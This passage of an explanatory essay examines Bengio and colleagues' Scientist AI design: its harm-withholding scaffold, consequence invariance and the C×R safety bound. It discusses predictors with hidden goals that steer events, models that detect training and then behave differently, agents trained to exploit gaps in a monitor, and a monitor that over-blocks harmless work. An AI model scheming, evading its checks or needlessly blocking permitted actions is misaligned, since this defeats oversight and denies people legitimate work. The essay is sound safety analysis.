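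A scaffold of ordinary code around both networks controls whether to release an answer. It uses the predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm if it releases the answer and if it withholds it. It converts both probabilities to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by at least a set limit. With a limit of 0.5, the scaffold withholds an answer that raises the probability of harm from 1% to 2%, because the log-odds rise by 0.70. It releases an answer that raises the probability from 30% to 31%, because the log-odds rise by only 0.05. The rule is therefore stricter about the same one-point increase when the harm is otherwise unlikely.

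The scaffold also deals with forecasts that change what they predict. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested asking Scientist AI about a world where it doesn't exist, much as one would ask a counterfactual oracle. In the 2026 design, the scaffold looks for a forecast that stays correct after publication. If several do, it may choose the one with the least predicted harm. For example, if forecasts of a 10%, 60% and 90% chance of a bank run would each prove correct once published, it could publish 10%. This would deliberately influence the outcome, but people could read and change the rule behind the choice.

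### Consequence invariance

The other source of hidden goals is training that rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. The design removes this source through consequence invariance, which means that nothing in training may reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of the actual, expected or desired effects of using it. The predictor can still learn to forecast those effects. If it is asked whether an announcement would start a bank run, training scores its answer by how well it matches the evidence, regardless of whether the bank survives.

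This rule also restricts developers. They may use fixed data to compare versions of a network saved during training, but they may not try two versions on customers and keep the one that gets better results, as companies routinely do with other software. They may include records of what earlier answers caused in the data for a later training run, where the predictor has to explain them like any other event.

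Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance mathematically. They consider two futures that share the same past and are equally likely under the prior, such as a coin landing heads or tails, and swap their labels everywhere. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats the relabelled predictor exactly as it treated the original. Training that favoured predictors for bringing about heads would fail this test, because it would favour different predictors after the swap.

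In one example from Bengio and colleagues, a counter moves one step left or right at a time, and forecasting a move to the right makes that move more likely. A predictor with a hidden goal of keeping the counter at +10 would forecast "right" below 10 and "left" above it. A consequence-invariant predictor can't do this, because any pull towards +10 has to come with an equal pull towards −10. It could still hold the counter at 0, because swapping left and right leaves 0 unchanged. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say the protection depends on how many such symmetries exist. It isn't obvious what the mirror image would be for a harm like copying the system to an outside server.

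### The main bound

A trained predictor will never match the posterior perfectly, so training might produce an imperfect one that is dangerous. The main result, Theorem 5.26, limits the chance of this. The designers first specify a harm and how large an increase in its log-odds they will accept. A predictor counts as dangerous if its answers, after the scaffold has withheld the risky ones, would raise the log-odds by more than this compared with never answering. At every step of training,

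probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R describes networks before training. Every network that random starting weights could produce can be grouped into narrow bands by how far its answers are from the posterior overall, and R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any band. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous networks within a band. If R is 10⁻¹² and C is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion. If C is 10¹² with the same R, the limit is 1, so the theorem rules nothing out.

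The theorem assumes that some finite C holds throughout training, and that training never produces a kind of network that random starting weights could not produce. Given these assumptions, the proof takes a few lines because it only adds up the bands. The main uncertainty is whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that C should be small because training contains no signal about consequences, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. They also argue that R should be small because dangerous predictors are rare.

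They concede that nobody can calculate either number directly in practice. Sampling would be difficult too. A network with random weights almost never predicts well, so random samples provide little information about the band that a finished predictor would occupy. They suggest borrowing methods from statistical physics to sample the rare networks that do predict well.

The safety case also needs an assumption about the scaffold, because many individually acceptable answers might add up to an unacceptable risk. If 100 answers each added 0.1 to the log-odds of a harm, and these increases accumulated, the chance of harm would go from 1% to more than 99%, even though each answer was within a per-answer limit of 0.5. Bengio and colleagues say a real system requires establishing how such risks combine, for example by setting a limit on the total across the scaffold's answers.

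### Twenty errors and one shared cause

The argument for a small R is that a serious harm usually takes more than one mistake. To help a plan succeed over several months, the predictor would have to rate many dangerous answers as safe, and those errors would all have to advance the plan. If the plan needs 20 errors, each with an independent chance of 0.1, the chance of all 20 is 0.1²⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. Bengio and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a mental-health chatbot gradually harms 100 users over 100 critical exchanges each. If the predictor has an independent one in 100 chance of misjudging each exchange, the chance of misjudging all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

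These numbers depend heavily on the errors being independent. Suppose the network has a one in 1,000 chance of learning a false rule that causes all 20 errors, such as that requests from people who claim to be safety researchers are harmless. The chance of all 20 errors is then at least 10⁻³, which is 10¹⁷ times higher than if they were independent. Shared causes of this kind seem quite likely because the same network makes every judgement, and a hidden goal would be another such cause.

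Bengio and colleagues say their theorem doesn't assume independence, because R is the actual share of dangerous networks, whatever causes their errors. This is correct, but it means that the tiny numbers are not evidence that R is small. In an appendix, they argue instead that predictors can differ from the posterior in a vast number of ways, and that only a few combinations serve a particular harm. They acknowledge that this advantage could disappear if many networks with similar scores share the dangerous errors. The design requires training to include questions about harm, which should penalise a false rule of this kind, though this helps most with the sorts of harm the designers thought to include.

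### What the case leaves out and what exists so far

The bound applies only to hidden goals in the predictor itself. It doesn't cover people misusing an honest predictor, which was the danger that worried Karnofsky most in 2011. It also doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, agents built on top of the predictor, groups of predictors that interact, or attackers who tamper with the data or write deceptive questions. Because the theorem measures danger by the posterior's own forecasts, it can't account for a hazard that the data don't reveal.

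So far, Scientist AI exists mainly as a design. Bengio and colleagues report no experiments in their 2026 paper, which came 17 months after the original proposal. They suggest training many predictors from different starting points and searching for dangerous ones. Finding many dangerous predictors with similar scores would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it. They also suggest retraining an existing language model on the new kind of data for comparison, although the real system would be trained from scratch.

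LawZero's *Research* page describes one set of experiments on ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion weights. Researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. The models could often answer perfectly. Some training methods cause similar disturbances, so a model might recognise when it is in training and could then behave differently afterwards. That possibility matters for any safety test, but the experiments don't show whether Scientist AI would work. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) said Nvidia had donated computing power for training and evaluating "core components" at scale, which suggests that the whole system was still some way off.

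### Objections and replies

The oldest objection is that goals could emerge anyway. Yudkowsky argued that good answers require a powerful search, and a network that learns to search might also learn to steer events so that its predictions come true. Bengio and colleagues reply that training never rewards steering, that the predictor keeps no memory between questions, and that a hidden strategy would have to produce many coordinated errors, which the training penalises. They also expect the explainer's hypotheses to reveal a strategy the system can put into words, but admit that beliefs it can't express in language might go undetected.

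The system might also decide that a hostile agent had shaped its data, as in the anthropic capture Hubinger and colleagues feared. Bengio and colleagues answer that a predictor can believe such an agent exists without becoming one. The belief should also raise the predictor's estimates of harm and make the scaffold more cautious. These are good reasons to expect fewer hidden goals than in a system trained by reinforcement learning on the results of its actions. Whether there would be few enough depends on C and R, which nobody has measured.

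Another objection is that a system without goals would fall behind the leading models, because it learns nothing from acting and costs too much to train. Bengio and colleagues reply that the scaffold or human researchers can run searches and experiments and feed the results to the predictor. They also argue, but haven't tested, that sorting the records removes no information, so the same amount of data and computing should produce a predictor with as much knowledge as an ordinary language model. Their rules also don't seem to forbid practice on mathematics problems with fixed answers, which has contributed a lot to recent models.

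Money may be a bigger obstacle. Even the full C$300 million is less than Anthropic's average revenue over four days in the first half of 2026. Running the system could also be expensive. Each answer needs at least three predictions, one for the question and two for the risk of harm. If the system averages each prediction over 20 sets of hypotheses, the total rises to at least 60. Bengio and colleagues say that accuracy will improve with resources and that the system can abstain when it is unsure, but they don't estimate the cost of matching a leading model.

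Scientist AI may also come too late if developers build dangerous agents before it works. The 2026 paper doesn't answer this objection, but Bengio has offered two partial replies elsewhere. The first is to slow other developers down. CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* reports that he wants companies, governments and the laboratories' own employees to stop developing ever more capable systems. A six-week pause like Anthropic's would do little for a project that has yet to publish results from a prototype, so this reply depends on governments agreeing to a much longer one. The second reply, from the 2025 proposal, is that Scientist AI can check what powerful agents do if society builds them anyway.

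### Checking other developers' agents

Checking agents has become one of the project's main planned uses. In LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), its head of research and development, Iulian Serban, calls Scientist AI "the ideal solution for monitoring and guard-railing frontier AI systems." Before an agent sent an email or changed a database, the predictor would estimate the chance of various harms, and the scaffold would block the action if the risk was too high. Customers could keep their agents without anyone having to approve each step. A predictor trained differently from the agent also seems less likely to share the agent's faults than a second copy of the same model would.

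Even an accurate check would interrupt a lot of harmless work. Suppose agents take a million actions a day, ten of them dangerous, and the predictor catches 99% of the dangerous ones but wrongly blocks one in 1,000 harmless ones. It would then block about 1,000 harmless actions a day. Blocking can also do damage, for instance when an agent is halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new system. Bengio and colleagues note that their analysis treats withholding an answer as the safe choice, and that agents would need some other safe action to fall back on.

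Checking agents also revives Yudkowsky's objection that somebody has to define which effects count as harmful. Bengio and colleagues accept that a definition able to withstand a powerful optimiser would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They say theirs can be imperfect, because nothing trains the predictor to get around it. But if a developer trains an agent by reinforcement learning with the check in place, training will reward any profitable action that the check lets through, including harmful actions that the definition misses. Bengio and colleagues expect some resistance to simple tricks, since the predictor would treat a hidden instruction to ignore the rules as a record that somebody wrote those words. But their bound excludes deceptive questions, so it offers little evidence of how well the check would hold up against a capable agent.

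LawZero says its current research includes "agentic extensions" of the predictor, which would do more than give answers and check actions. A scaffold could query the predictor about what each possible action would lead to, choose one and carry it out. This is close to the "master program" that Tallinn described in 2011. Bengio and colleagues accept that such a system could be an agent even if the predictor inside it has no goals. The system's goals would be in code that people can read, and each action would have to pass the check first, but the researchers have not yet made a safety case for the combination.
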